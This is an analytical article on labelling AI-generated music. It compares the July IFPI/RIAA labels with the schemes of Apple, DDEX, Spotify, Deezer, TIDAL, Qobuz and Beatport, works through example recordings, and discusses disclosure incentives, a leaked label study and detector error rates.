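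The Academy backs the July labels, but eligibility under its own rule depends on whether people contributed enough in each award category, while the labels depend on what AI did to the recording as a whole. Telisha Jones could probably enter a Xania Monet track for a songwriting award because of her lyrics, even though the track would fall under AI-Generated. Blanco Brown's "Walk My Walk" would need no label and could compete for a performance award, but it could not win for songwriting if AI wrote the whole song.

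The Academy also says that a human contribution can be too small to count. The labels need a similar threshold for AI contributions. At present, only the word "expressive" excludes small ones, and it is undefined.

### Separation tools that generate sound

Researchers have already built generative separation software, so people labeling a track have to take separation into account. *FLOMSS* (Cui, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sony, treats separation as a form of generation. Its model starts with the full mix plus random noise and, in ten steps, turns it into a new version of one part, such as the vocal, referring to the original mix throughout.

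Cui and colleagues compared this model with a non-generative one built on the same network. The generative model produced more convincing vocals, with a balance of frequencies closer to the real singing, but they followed the exact sound wave less accurately. It scored 5.1 decibels against the other model's 6.9 on a standard measure of accuracy, where higher is better. The best non-generative system in the comparison scored 10.9, so engineers who want accuracy still have good reason to avoid generative models.

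Smaragdis, who advised on MAL, also co-wrote *User-Guided Generative Source Separation* (Wen, Kim and Smaragdis, 2025). The paper describes a model that generates the wanted instrument from random noise, guided by the mix and by a user who hums the tune. Thirteen listeners rated its separation 83 out of 100 on average, against 51 for a masking version of the same design and 90 for the real instrument. The masking version often left traces of other instruments, while the generative one was cleaner but occasionally got the timbre wrong. The model worked on low-fidelity mono audio, so these results don't show that it is ready for commercial records.

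In a tenth of the training examples, Wen and colleagues removed the mix and had the model produce the instrument from the tune alone. The same network can therefore recover a recorded guitar part from a mix or generate a new one from a tune.

A third paper, *Decoupled Latent Flow Matching for Few-Step Joint Vocal-Accompaniment Separation* (2026), covers generating a vocal and its accompaniment from a mix of the two, which is almost exactly the job Lennon's demo required. If McCartney had used a model like that, the words, tune and timing would still be Lennon's, but software would have synthesised all the audio of his voice. On a strict reading, AI would have generated the lead vocal and the record would get the black tile. That seems wrong, because fans would hear practically the same performance as on the version made with MAL.

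A better question is whether the software added any performance that was not on the tape. It did not do so where Lennon's voice is audible under the piano. But if the piano drowned out a syllable, a generative model might fill in a plausible one, and nobody could compare it with what he sang. Martin's cake test might not reveal the addition either, because Cui and colleagues tried versions of their model that force the generated parts to add up exactly to the original mix.

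### Five uses of AI, from light to heavy

An artist deciding whether a use of AI needs a label therefore has to check whether the tool generated sound and whether the result is an expressive element, because the AI-Assisted label requires both. The table's classifications apply when the rest of the recording is human-made.

| Use of AI | Does it generate sound? | Is the result expressive? | Label it would probably fall under |
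|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hum and hiss | Usually not | No | None |
| Correcting a singer's pitch | Usually not | Often | None |
| Automated mastering | Usually not | Rarely | None |
| Rebuilding a damaged passage | Often | Depends on what is missing | None for a tiny gap, unclear for a sung line |
| Generating a missing instrument | Yes | Yes | AI-Assisted, or AI-Generated if the part is "key" |

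**Noise removal** stays unlabeled even if the tool is generative, because the only change the listener hears is less noise. The Grammy rulebook defines a restoration engineer as someone who removes noise to "surface the desired audio content", which implies that the content was already there. It describes these engineers as having creative expertise, but skilled cleaning doesn't add a creative element to the music.

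Pitch correction is the opposite case. The melody of a lead vocal is expressive, and many listeners recognise heavy correction as an effect, but ordinary correction isn't generative because it moves notes that a person sang. If expressiveness alone decided the label, many pop records would be AI-Assisted. A tool that synthesised the line from scratch, even if its maker called it pitch correction, would be generating a lead vocal with new timing and vibrato.

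Automated mastering mostly adjusts loudness and tone, and ARIA disregards it under its chart guidance. Some generative tools can also add high frequencies that an old tape never captured. Those frequencies are new sound, but few people would consider a small change, such as a slightly brighter cymbal, a creative element.

**Rebuilding a damaged passage** is the hardest of the five. If a fault on the tape destroys a hundredth of a second of a held note, software can fill the gap from the sound on either side, which involves no choice about how to sing the note. If five seconds are missing, the software has to predict how the singer would have phrased a whole line. An engineer could instead copy the same line from another chorus, which requires no generation.

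Lennon left a few lines of his demo unfinished. If the producers had used software to generate new words there in his voice, they might have described it as completing or restoring the song, but there was no performance of those words to restore. The July wording doesn't settle which label that recording would get.

**Generating a missing instrument** meets both conditions. "Now and Then" would fall under AI-Assisted if software had generated its strings. It might fall under AI-Generated if software had generated the piano that McCartney played, since the song began as a voice and a piano.

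### Setting the threshold

If any use of machine learning were enough for AI-Assisted, the white tile would soon appear on most new recordings, because AI tools for cleaning and mastering are becoming ordinary studio equipment. It would also appear on old recordings such as "Love Me Do", the Beatles' first single, from 1962, which is on the other side of the "Now and Then" single. Engineers restored it from two old vinyl copies and used MAL to separate the parts for a new stereo mix. Listeners would learn nothing useful from an AI label on that record, and would have good reason to ignore the same label on a song with a generated choir.

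If the threshold for labelling is too high, some generated performances will go unlabelled. Suppose a guitarist records a clumsy solo and the producer runs it through an "enhance" tool, which returns a fluent solo with different timing and several new notes. If enhancement never counts, the track needs no label, even though nobody played the solo that listeners hear. Artists would also have an incentive to describe generation as repair.

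Although the high threshold would be worse for people listening to that guitar solo, who would be misled about who played it, the low threshold would do more damage to the scheme as a whole, because a label on nearly everything is useless. IFPI and its partners could avoid most of both problems by setting the threshold for AI-Assisted at the point where a generative model supplies notes, words or phrasing that nobody performed. "Now and Then" and "Love Me Do" would remain unlabeled, but the enhanced solo would be labeled. Companies that make studio software would have to tell producers when a repair tool generates new material.

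Credits can still list uses of AI below that threshold. Official Charts' *The Beatles' Now and Then* reproduces the credits for "Now and Then", which list "Source Separation / MAL" and name Emile de la Rey as head of machine learning. Fans can learn more from these credits than from a white tile, and the credits don't imply that software performed on the record.

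## How streaming services' own labels divide the same recordings

Several streaming services had begun labeling AI music before July 2026, and their categories differ from the IFPI and RIAA labels. Apple tags the recording and the song separately. Spotify can credit AI with a single part, such as the vocals, while Deezer and TIDAL tag only tracks made entirely by AI. Blanco Brown's version of "Walk My Walk", for example, would need neither IFPI/RIAA label and get no tag on Deezer, but Apple could mark it "Made With AI" if software wrote the song.

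### Apple's tags

Apple Music introduced its Transparency Tags in March 2026. There were four at first, and a record label or distributor could put several on the same track, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*. Apple has since added a fifth, called Persona. In the October edition of its delivery specification, Apple (2026) defines them as follows:

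- **Track:** AI generated a material portion of the sound recording.
- **Composition:** AI generated a material portion of the lyrics or of another component of the composition.
- **Artwork:** AI generated a material portion of the album artwork, still or moving.
- **Music Video:** AI generated a material portion of the visuals.
- **Persona:** AI generated a realistic human figure that people could mistake for a real person.

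The specification includes a sample file for Björk's 2004 album *Medúlla*, in which one song has every tag except Artwork, which applies to the album. The file is only a template and doesn't describe how she made the album, but it shows that the tags work independently of one another.

Apple does not specify how much AI content counts as "material". When the tags came out, 9to5Mac reported that each label or distributor decides what qualifies as AI content, much as it already does with genres and credits. An AI-generated choir in every chorus would probably be material, but a faint AI-generated hum under one verse probably would not.

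Each Apple tag has only one level. A band that adds a generated choir would get the Track tag, and so would someone who typed one sentence into Suno and published the result. The July labels separate those two recordings but don't cover songwriting, which Apple's tags do.

On 20 August Apple told its partners by email that tags would become compulsory wherever AI created a material portion of the content. The email also mentions "AI-platform-generated" content, which Apple defines as anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service", according to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). This category is close to the July "AI-Generated" label, but the October specification has no separate tag for it.

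Listeners would see the tags as "Made With AI" labels "later this year", according to the email quoted in *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026). By early December, there seemed to be no report that the labels had appeared.

The October specification still lists the tags as optional, which may be consistent with compulsory disclosure, since a recording made without AI has no tag to deliver. But Apple assumes "none" when a tag is missing, so its data cannot distinguish a recording made without AI from one whose distributor never asked whether AI was used.

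Alston reports that Apple will display the same "Made With AI" label for tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. Listeners who see only that label won't know whether AI generated the vocals, the chorus lyrics or the cover, even though Apple will have collected that information.

### DDEX fields and Spotify's AI credits

DDEX, the metadata standards body, added AI disclosure to the message that distributors use to deliver a release. Its *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite* dates the change to version 4.3.1, which lets a sender state that a generative AI tool made a recording, or one contribution to it, "fully or in part". Version 4.3.2 only corrected an unrelated field, though some guides credit it with the change.

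LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a distributor's guide for clients who send it releases in this format, documents three fields:

- `ContainsAI` describes a recording, a cover image or a whole release. Its value is None, Partly or All.
- `AiContribution` describes one contributor's work and takes the same three values.
- `SpecialContributor` replaces the contributor's name when AI did the whole job. Its only value is GenerativeAI.

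In LabelGrid's example, a producer called Sarah Chen has an `AiContribution` of None, and the vocalist on the same recording is listed as GenerativeAI with a value of All. A named person cannot have a value above Partly.

LabelGrid's clients answer one question about the recording and another about the song, each with four possible answers, and LabelGrid converts their answers into these values. "No generative AI was used" becomes None and "Entirely generated with AI" becomes All. "Minor AI assistance only" and "AI generated material portions" both become Partly, so the field LabelGrid sends to the streaming service doesn't show which of the two the client chose.

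LabelGrid then sets the track's `ContainsAI` to the higher of the two answers, so a track with an entirely AI-generated song gets `All` even if the recording used no AI. The rule seems to be LabelGrid's own, because DDEX's release notes describe a disclosure about how the recording was made. Another distributor could read the notes literally and send `None` for the same track.

DDEX itself describes the disclosure as working at "a very simple level" for now, and says that discussions about extending it continue.

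Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would support the standard. Its version has five categories: vocals, instrumentation, composition, post-production and lyrics. Its AI credits began to appear in the Song Credits panel of the mobile app on 16 April 2026, according to Interspace Music's *AI Disclosure Just Became a Delivery Field*. They appear only if the artist chose to disclose AI use through a label or distributor. The music-credits company Sound Credit lists Believe, CD Baby, DistroKid and EMPIRE among the distributors that joined the announcement.

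In a guide for artists, the company Dynamoi gives examples of how the categories might work. Someone who generates a whole track in Suno would disclose vocals, instrumentation and composition. Someone who sings over generated music would disclose only instrumentation and composition. A song made by people but mastered with AI would get only a post-production credit.

These credits identify which part of a recording used AI, which the July labels don't, but they don't show how much of that part AI made. A singer who generates one backing harmony and a producer who generates the entire lead vocal could both get an AI credit for vocals, although the first recording would fall under AI-Assisted and the second under AI-Generated. Listeners also have to open the credits to see that AI was used.

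### Spotify's badge for invented artists

Spotify has a separate AI Persona badge for artists rather than recordings. It marks artists whose public persona is a realistic, AI-generated person, according to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026). Spotify announced the badge on 11 August and began applying it in mid-September. Spotify said that thousands of artists had the badge by 20 October.

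Spotify's badge depends on the profile photo, the header image and any cover art that depicts the artist. It doesn't apply to someone who makes music with AI but appears as a real person, under a stage name or as a cartoon. "AI Persona" means the artist declared it, and "Likely AI Persona" means Spotify made that decision after reviewing the profile. Listeners can tap the badge to see which label applies.

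An artist can therefore have either the badge or the July label without the other. Breaking Rust has a generated voice and a generated image, so if the image is realistic, "Walk My Walk" would probably have both. "BBL Drizzy" would fall under AI-Generated, but King Willonius would have no badge because he is a real comedian. A singer who performed every note herself but used a generated face for her profile would have the badge and no label.

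Xania Monet is a harder case because Telisha Jones, a real poet, calls Monet an extension of herself, which sounds like a stage name. Spotify's badge would probably still apply if Monet's pictures show a realistic woman who doesn't exist, because Spotify bases it on the person pictured, not on who wrote the lyrics.

The badge also restricts how an artist is recommended, which the AI credits don't seem to do. Spotify leaves music by AI Personas out of its editorial and personalised recommendations unless a listener has deliberately engaged with the artist, for instance by following them. Under this rule, the shy singer would lose those recommendations, while someone who published entirely generated tracks behind a logo would not. That makes sense if the aim is to stop listeners from feeling deceived about a person, but it's a poor way to limit generated music.

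Apple's Persona tag follows nearly the same definition. It requires that the artist's public identity center on a human who does not correspond to any real living person and is depicted realistically enough to fool people. Apple says the tag does not depend on whether the artist used AI in the music. However, Apple puts the tag in each track's metadata, so if it also leads to a "Made With AI" label, that label could appear beside a recording made entirely by people.

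### Tags and bans for fully generated tracks

Deezer says it was the first streaming service to detect and tag AI music across its platform, in 2025. Deezer also says its software can identify "100% AI-generated" music from generators including Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. TIDAL set out a similar policy in June 2026. It tags tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and stops them from earning royalties.

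The word "fully" makes this category much narrower than AI-Generated. A recording of a live band with an AI-generated singer would get the black tile under the July definitions but, if "fully" is read literally, no label from Deezer or TIDAL. Deezer's 44% figure for new uploads counts only fully generated tracks, so if its detector is accurate, the share that would be labeled AI-Generated under the July definitions is at least 44%, and probably higher.

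Reports disagree about Qobuz's policy. Music Business Worldwide says Qobuz announced its own detection system in February and said it would tag AI-generated tracks and remove those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams. Stereogum says Qobuz bans AI-generated music entirely, as Bandcamp does. The first account is more specific and describes an announcement by Qobuz, and a total ban would make a separate rule against impersonation unnecessary. But the first account is also older, so Qobuz may have tightened its policy since.

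Beatport, a download store used mainly by DJs, announced in August that it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones, Stereogum reports. Its scheme is the closest of any service's to the July labels because it also separates AI-generated from AI-assisted music, but customers would see only the AI-assisted tag. If Beatport takes "fully" literally, the track by the live band with the generated singer would stay on sale as AI-assisted, although it would be AI-Generated under the July labels.

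YouTube Music began adding an AI label to its player in October, according to Li's *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (2026).

### Where the schemes differ

| Scheme | What it describes | Levels | Threshold | Does an AI-written song count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July labels | The recording | Two | "Some expressive elements", then "the primary portion" | No |
| Apple's tags | Recording, song, artwork, video and artist's image, separately | One per tag | "A material portion" | Yes |
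| DDEX fields | The recording and each contribution | Two, Partly and All | Any part | Yes, in the writers' credits |
| Spotify's AI credits | Parts of a track | One per part | Any use the artist discloses | Yes |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist's image | One, declared or "likely" | A realistic human who doesn't exist | No |
| Deezer and TIDAL | The recording | One | All of it | Apparently not |
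| Qobuz | The recording | One | "AI-generated" | Apparently not |
| Beatport | The track | Two, one of them banned | Any assistance, then all of it | Unclear |

The streaming services' labels differ most clearly from the industry's on composition, as the distributor RouteNote pointed out in July when it compared Apple's tags with the industry's labels. Detection software can't cover composition, but Apple and Spotify rely on disclosure, so they can ask about any use of AI.

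The thresholds are harder to compare because each scheme words them differently. Apple's "material" presumably means more than "some expressive elements" and less than "the primary portion", so its threshold probably falls within the AI-Assisted category. A recording with a ten-second generated harmony might therefore get the white AI-Assisted tile but no Apple tag.

### Ten recordings under each scheme

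Every cell in the next table is inferred from the published rules, not taken from labels that services have applied. The table assumes that everyone disclosed everything, that AI wrote all of "Walk My Walk", and that Suno kept Harrison Walker's melody and phrasing on "I Run". It leaves out Apple's tags for images and videos. The `ContainsAI` column follows LabelGrid's rule, and the Qobuz cells follow Music Business Worldwide's account.

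| Recording | July label | Apple tags | `ContainsAI` | Spotify AI credits | Deezer, TIDAL, Qobuz | Beatport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | AI-Generated | Track, Composition | All | Vocals, instrumentation, composition, lyrics | Tag | Ban |
| "Walk My Walk", Blanco Brown | None | Composition | All | Composition, lyrics | None | Unclear |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | AI-Generated | Track, Composition | All | Vocals, instrumentation, composition | Tag | Ban |
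| "Jag vet, du är inte min", Jacub | AI-Generated | Track, perhaps Composition | Partly | Vocals, perhaps others | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Where That Came From", Randy Travis | Either | Track | Partly | Vocals | None | AI-assisted |
| "I Run", original | Either | Track | Partly | Vocals | None | AI-assisted |
| "I Run", with Kaitlin Aragon | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| "BBL Drizzy", King Willonius | AI-Generated | Track, Composition | All | Vocals, instrumentation, composition | Tag | Ban |
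| "U My Everything", Sexyy Red and Drake | AI-Assisted, probably | Track and Composition, if the sample is "material" | Partly | Vocals, instrumentation, composition | None | AI-assisted |
| "Now and Then", the Beatles | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Spotify's credits are the most favorable to Jones. Only the Spotify column distinguishes her track from the Breaking Rust one, because her list of AI contributions doesn't include "lyrics". Apple's Composition tag covers both words and music, and Suno wrote her melody, so her tags would be the same as those of someone who wrote nothing.

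The two recordings with a converted voice are easier to classify under Apple's and DDEX's schemes than under the July scheme, because neither requires a choice between "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". Apple asks only whether AI generated a material portion, and a new lead voice surely qualifies. DDEX's "Partly" also fits, because a person and a model both contributed to the vocal.

"Now and Then" could still cause some confusion. DDEX's fields are for generative AI, which the Beatles' producers apparently didn't use. But an artist who had read Dynamoi's advice about mastering might think that separating John Lennon's voice from a piano deserved a post-production credit.

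### One recording, several answers

If Brown sent his version of "Walk My Walk" to LabelGrid, he would answer that he used no generative AI in the recording and that AI wrote the whole song, assuming he knew that it had.

Brown's track needs no label under the July definitions. LabelGrid sets `ContainsAI` to All in the DDEX message, the same value as for the Breaking Rust version. Apple's Composition tag applies, so listeners will see "Made With AI" if Apple's plan goes ahead. Spotify's credits list AI for composition and lyrics. Deezer shows no label because its software detects human singing and real instruments. The Persona badge doesn't apply because the photos show Brown himself.

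None of these results is false, but a fan who reads "Made With AI" beside a country singer's name will probably suspect that the voice is AI-generated. The voice is the part Brown is proudest of having done himself. Without a label, the fan has no reason to suspect that AI was used. Spotify's credits avoid both mistakes if the fan looks at them.

### Converting DDEX data into the July labels

If distributors already send DDEX fields, a streaming service could try to derive the July label from them without asking artists for more information. The obvious rule would label recordings marked All as AI-Generated and those marked Partly as AI-Assisted, and leave those marked None unlabeled.

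This rule gives a sensible answer for six of the ten recordings in the table and a wrong one for two. Brown's version would get the black tile because of its songwriting. Jacub's would get the white one, because Stellar says that AI made the voice and only parts of the music, and the rule has no way to identify the voice as the lead. The remaining two, "Where That Came From" and the original "I Run", would become AI-Assisted by default, although the July wording leaves their label open.

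A better rule would ignore `ContainsAI` and look at the individual credits:

1. Discard the credits for songwriting, artwork and anything else outside the recording.
2. If every remaining credit is None, apply no label.
3. If the lead vocalist is GenerativeAI, or if every performer is, apply AI-Generated.
4. If only minor parts are GenerativeAI, and named people with a value of None performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, apply AI-Assisted.
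5. Send everything else to a person.

This corrects the results for Brown and Jacub, but it needs detail that the data may not contain. In LabelGrid's example, the generated singer's role is just "Vocalist", which could mean the lead or someone in the choir. The sampled singer on "U My Everything" might also be listed as "Vocalist", and a poorly written program could then give the track a black tile despite its two human rappers. Credits also don't show whether a guitar part is "key" or a piano is "primary".

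The value "Partly" is also difficult to convert to the July labels, because it covers recordings that those labels may treat differently. James Dupré's vocal on the Travis record would be marked "Partly", because he sang it and a model changed the voice. A lead vocal with one AI-generated verse might be too, as might a track mastered with an AI tool. The July wording is unclear about the two vocals, and the mastered track probably needs no label.

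Converting in the other direction also loses information. AI-Assisted would become Partly, but AI-Generated could become either Partly or All, and neither label would identify the contributor.

Automatic conversion would therefore work for the simplest recordings, which may well be the majority, given how many uploads are entirely generated. For the rest, someone who knows the recording would need to answer the July question directly. IFPI and its partners say that metadata will support the labels and that they will work with standard-setting bodies, so it would make sense to give the July label its own field in the DDEX message. Software could then check the label against the credits and catch contradictions, such as a track marked AI-Assisted with GenerativeAI as its lead vocalist.

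## Who applies the labels and whether they can be checked

IFPI and its partners did not say who should decide whether a recording is AI-Generated or AI-Assisted. The artist or record company would almost certainly decide, because the metadata starts with them. No major streaming service appears to have adopted the two labels by early December 2026. If one does, detection software could catch many entirely generated tracks that nobody declared, but it could not reliably choose between the labels. European law now requires AI companies to mark the audio their systems produce. These marks can help show that someone used AI, but not how much of the recording it made.

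### From the studio to the screen

The invented song has a human singer, guitarist and drummer and a generated choir. When the producer makes the choir, she knows which part is synthetic and which tool it came from. Her project file keeps the choir separate from the other parts. She then exports the finished mix as a single audio file, which normally contains none of this history, and sends it to the record company.

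Someone at the company fills in the distributor's form, perhaps months later, and the streaming service eventually decides what to show.

| Who | What they know | What they could lose by disclosing | How the information can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Which parts AI generated, and with which tool | Work, if clients think software did the job | It stays in the project file |
| Artist and record company | What the producer told them | Listeners, and in some countries a chart place | Nobody asks the producer |
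| Distributor | What the client entered | Clients, who may prefer a distributor that asks less | The form has no suitable question, or the delivery leaves out the field |
| Streaming service | The metadata, and any detection result | The goodwill of artists and record companies | The app shows nothing, or one general label |

The producer knows the most about how a recording was made but is furthest from the listener, so AI use can go unreported without anyone lying. Interspace Music warns that if a distributor skips the AI fields, the metadata arrives blank. The company has a commercial interest because it sells distribution, but the warning is correct, and Apple Music treats a blank as a statement that no AI was used.

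Credits were unreliable long before generative AI. Youbeat's *The Music Industry Just Proposed a Standard for Labeling AI Tracks* cites Sammy Andrews, founder of the agency Deviate Digital, who warned in 2025 that companies risked building new AI rules on catalogues full of inconsistent credits and missing data. A record company that doesn't know who played on a track may also not know whether AI generated part of it.

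One remedy is to record how music is made while it is being made. Venable's *The Infrastructure Challenge* (2026) takes up Andreea Gleeson's argument that the industry is trying to work this out afterwards. If the studio software kept a record, nobody would have to infer it from the finished sound. DDEX already has a standard for sending studio information, such as who played on a session, to the rest of the industry. Venable would add which AI model someone used, what it contributed, whether a singer agreed to the use of their voice and what people changed afterwards.

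This would solve the problem of forgetting, but it would be less useful against someone who wants to hide the choir, since they could generate it on a website and import it as an ordinary audio file. Even a perfect log would not settle which July label applies in hard cases. It could show that AI generated the drums from beginning to end, but a person would still have to decide whether the drums were "key". Venable recognises that a term like "AI-assisted" also has to keep its meaning as it passes from one company to the next, and asks which details should stay private. A producer might be happy to disclose a generated choir but not the prompt she typed.

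### Adoption since July

Three days after the announcement, Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support* (2026) reported that no major service had announced plans to adopt the labels. None seems to have done so since.

The streaming services have been developing their own labels instead. Spotify announced its AI Persona badge on 11 August, and Apple told its suppliers about its "Made With AI" labels nine days later. Both companies had seen the July proposal by then, but they chose different words and categories. They could still add the IFPI and RIAA labels later, but a service has less reason to add another scheme when it already has its own to explain to users.

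TIDAL went further on 24 November, when it announced that it would remove wholly AI-generated recordings from 9 December and refuse new ones. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) puts the number of tracks to be deleted at roughly 27 million. Until then, tagged tracks earned no royalties but stayed available to anyone who looked for them, according to *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (GeekRadar, 2026). TIDAL will still accept music made with AI assistance. A black tile is of little use on recordings that TIDAL deletes, but it could still apply to a live band with a generated singer if TIDAL doesn't count that as wholly generated.

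The Digital Media Association (DiMA) responded on the day of the announcement. It represents Amazon, Apple Music, Feed.fm, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, TIDAL and YouTube. Deezer, which has done the most to detect AI music, is not among them. DIMA (2026) neither accepted nor rejected the labels. Its chief executive, Graham Davies, said the members were following the announcement closely and looked forward to "more detailed and accurate AI metadata". He added that they rely on industry partners to get information from the creator to the fan.

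That in effect returns the job to the record companies, which is partly fair, because they control the metadata and a service can't display a label that nobody has sent. But it can also suit a service to wait. Distributors have little reason to build a field for the label until apps show it, and no app will show it while hardly any tracks carry it. IFPI and its partners promised only to "work with" services, distributors and standards bodies on implementation, and gave no timetable.

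Suno, the generator used for several of the recordings discussed here, also responded. Universal and Sony are suing it in a case that the RIAA coordinates, so it had reason to be wary of a scheme led by the RIAA. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*, the company said it was investing in tools that help artists disclose AI use, but it wanted "artists and platforms" to decide how to treat these issues. Hypebot's summary also lists rights holders and distributors among those Suno thinks should decide. Suno's statement mentions rights holders only as people it is working with, and the difference is notable because two of the largest are suing Suno.

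Suno thus supports disclosure by its users without endorsing these two labels. This position fits its interests, since most tracks made entirely on Suno would get the black tile, and Suno would presumably prefer that its customers describe themselves as artists who used a tool.

### Relying on disclosure

Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* contrasts Deezer, which detects and labels AI music itself, with Spotify, which wants creators, rights holders and distributors to supply the information. The July scheme is much closer to Spotify's approach because it is voluntary and relies on metadata.

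The best argument for disclosure is that the people who made a recording know things no one else can find out. In its August message to suppliers, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*, Apple called them "best positioned to know how their content was created". A producer can say that she generated the choir and recorded the drums, or that a singer performed the lead vocal before software changed the voice. Nobody can hear that a singer came first, yet it may decide which July label applies. Disclosure also avoids the worst kind of mistake, which is a service telling the public that a musician's own playing is fake.

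Spotify's Gustav Söderström says in PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* that consumers would like to know which tools were used to make their music, and that Spotify has worked with the industry to let uploaders include this in the metadata. Such a system should work well for artists who are open about using AI, such as Telisha Jones.

Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for licensing, and once led audio work at the AI company Stability AI. In *It's time for streaming services to act on AI music*, he argued that services should ban music from AI products trained on unlicensed data, or give it less weight in royalties and recommendations. In December 2026 he told the Guardian that the services were being "very permissive" and still relied too heavily on voluntary disclosure by uploaders, according to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton,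 2026).

Newton-Rex wants much more than accurate labels. In HeraldNet's *AI ‘cannibals’ eating into $20 billion music market*, he says AI music is shrinking the royalty pool for human artists, and that services could use detection to penalise AI tools that disregard musicians' rights. Someone could reject that policy and still accept his point about disclosure, which assumes only that people with something to hide won't disclose it.

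A person who uploads a fake song under a famous singer's name is unlikely to label it as AI-generated. Youbeat reports that Sony Music asked services to take down more than 135,000 songs by fraudsters who used generative AI to impersonate its artists.

Jeffrey Anthony (2026) argues in *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse* that self-reporting rewards silence, because a record company that discloses AI use accepts some stigma, while one that conceals it usually faces no consequences. He was writing about Apple in March, but the July scheme has the same weakness, and its announcement mentions no checks, penalties or appeals. Anthony’s reasoning holds up, although he benefits if people distrust self-reporting, since his Musical Form Institute certifies recordings as free of generative AI.

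Voluntary disclosure may still be useful. A record company with a reputation to protect may disclose an AI-generated choir simply because the distributor asked, while an anonymous uploader with 5,000 tracks may not. The labels would probably be most accurate for established artists and least accurate for bulk uploads, which contain most of the generated music.

Streaming services accept that they can't always trust uploaders to disclose AI use. Spotify said it "won't rely on self-disclosure alone" for its persona badge, but it still relies on disclosure alone for the music itself. Apple leaves tagging to its suppliers, but it has said what share of its uploads is entirely AI, so it must have some way of estimating AI use.

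Tim Ingham, founder of Music Business Worldwide, argued in a June editorial that services no longer had technical excuses. YouTube began detecting and labeling videos with significant amounts of AI in late May, even when the uploader hadn't disclosed it. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, had begun blocking tracks from unlicensed generators such as Suno in April. TIDAL expects distributors to identify AI-generated content before delivery and plans to enforce this, according to SonoSuite's *AI Music Distribution*. It makes sense for distributors to check tracks because they see everything their clients upload. But they also depend on those clients for income, and a strict distributor may lose some of them to a less strict one.

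### The leaked record company study

On 7 December 2026 the Guardian reported on a leaked study from one of the three major record companies, without naming the company. The study looked at how Deezer, TIDAL, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube label AI-generated music, so it tested the services' existing labels, not the two announced in July.

Houghton reports that AI-generated tracks with millions of plays had no AI label, and that the same fully generated release could be labeled on one service but not another. Examples included music by the well-known AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The study rated Deezer the most consistent of the five services.

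The services answered the Guardian in quite different ways:

- **YouTube** added labels to the tracks in question. It said all uploads must follow its community rules, however people made them.
- **Deezer** said its automatic detection can miss tracks that someone has altered to remove signs of AI, and that a future update would probably catch these ones.
- **Apple** said it was asking the record companies and distributors concerned to review the tracks and add tags.
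- **Spotify** said it was making the service more transparent and doesn't promote AI-generated music. It labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans.
- **TIDAL** did not respond.

The account of the same story by Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish news agency, differs on Apple. It reports that neither Apple nor TIDAL said whether it would label the content. Both accounts may be right, because a company can ask a distributor to add a tag without promising that the tag will appear.

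Spotify's reply is the weakest, because some of the AI artists the Guardian had flagged for presenting themselves as human musicians still had no label when the article came out. According to Houghton, Spotify's own rule should cover those cases. Spotify also responded about its badge for artists and did not explain how a listener could check a particular track.

Apple leaves labeling entirely to its suppliers, so after a newspaper pointed out untagged tracks, its next step was to ask the companies that had failed to tag them.

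The study has limits. A major record company competes with generated music for listeners and royalties. Neither Houghton nor Anadolu gives the number of tracks checked or the share without labels, and a few prominent failures can't show how common failure is. But the services' replies support the basic finding, since YouTube corrected the tracks and Deezer offered an explanation for missing them. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former head of the trade body UK Music, pointed to Deezer, TIDAL and YouTube and concluded that services can police AI music when they choose to.

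The findings are discouraging for the July labels because famous, entirely generated acts should be the easiest test of any labeling system. No one disputes which instrument is key, and journalists have already investigated these acts. The voluntary scheme also has to cover cases such as a generated choir on an obscure folk record, which will be harder to identify.

### How detection works

Developers build detection software by training a neural network on large numbers of generated and human-made tracks to tell the two apart. They usually first turn the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the recording has at each pitch over time.

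When a music generator converts its compressed version of a song back into audio, it can leave faint, regular patterns across the spectrogram that microphones and instruments don't produce. People can't hear these patterns, but a neural network can be trained to detect them.

A typical detector divides a track into short sections, scores each one and combines the scores. If the combined score is above a threshold, the service treats the track as AI-generated. The score is a measure of confidence that the track is AI-generated. A score of 60% does not mean that AI made 60% of the recording, so a middling score does not show that the AI-Assisted label applies.

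Lowering a detector's threshold catches more generated tracks but also wrongly flags more musicians' work as generated. New generators may leave different patterns, so developers have to keep updating their detectors. People can also alter audio so that a detector misses it, as Deezer acknowledged.

Anthony reports that when his institute checked more than 3,000 tracks from established independent labels, the software wrongly flagged about 7.5% of them, or around 225, as possibly AI-generated. Most were instrumentals, where the software had no voice to analyze and mistook room sound and noise picked up by the microphones for synthetic audio. Some of the flagged artists were Grammy nominees with decades-long careers.

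This is a single audit by an organisation that sells an alternative, and Anthony does not name the detector. "Possibly AI-generated" may also be a lower bar than a service would use before labeling a track in public. The audit therefore doesn't establish how often Deezer makes mistakes. But even a far better detector would cause problems at the scale of a streaming service. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, and when these are half of its uploads, it also receives about 90,000 other tracks. If its software wrongly flagged 7.5% of those other tracks, it would mislabel about 6,750 a day. At an error rate of 1% it would mislabel about 900, and at 0.1% about 90.

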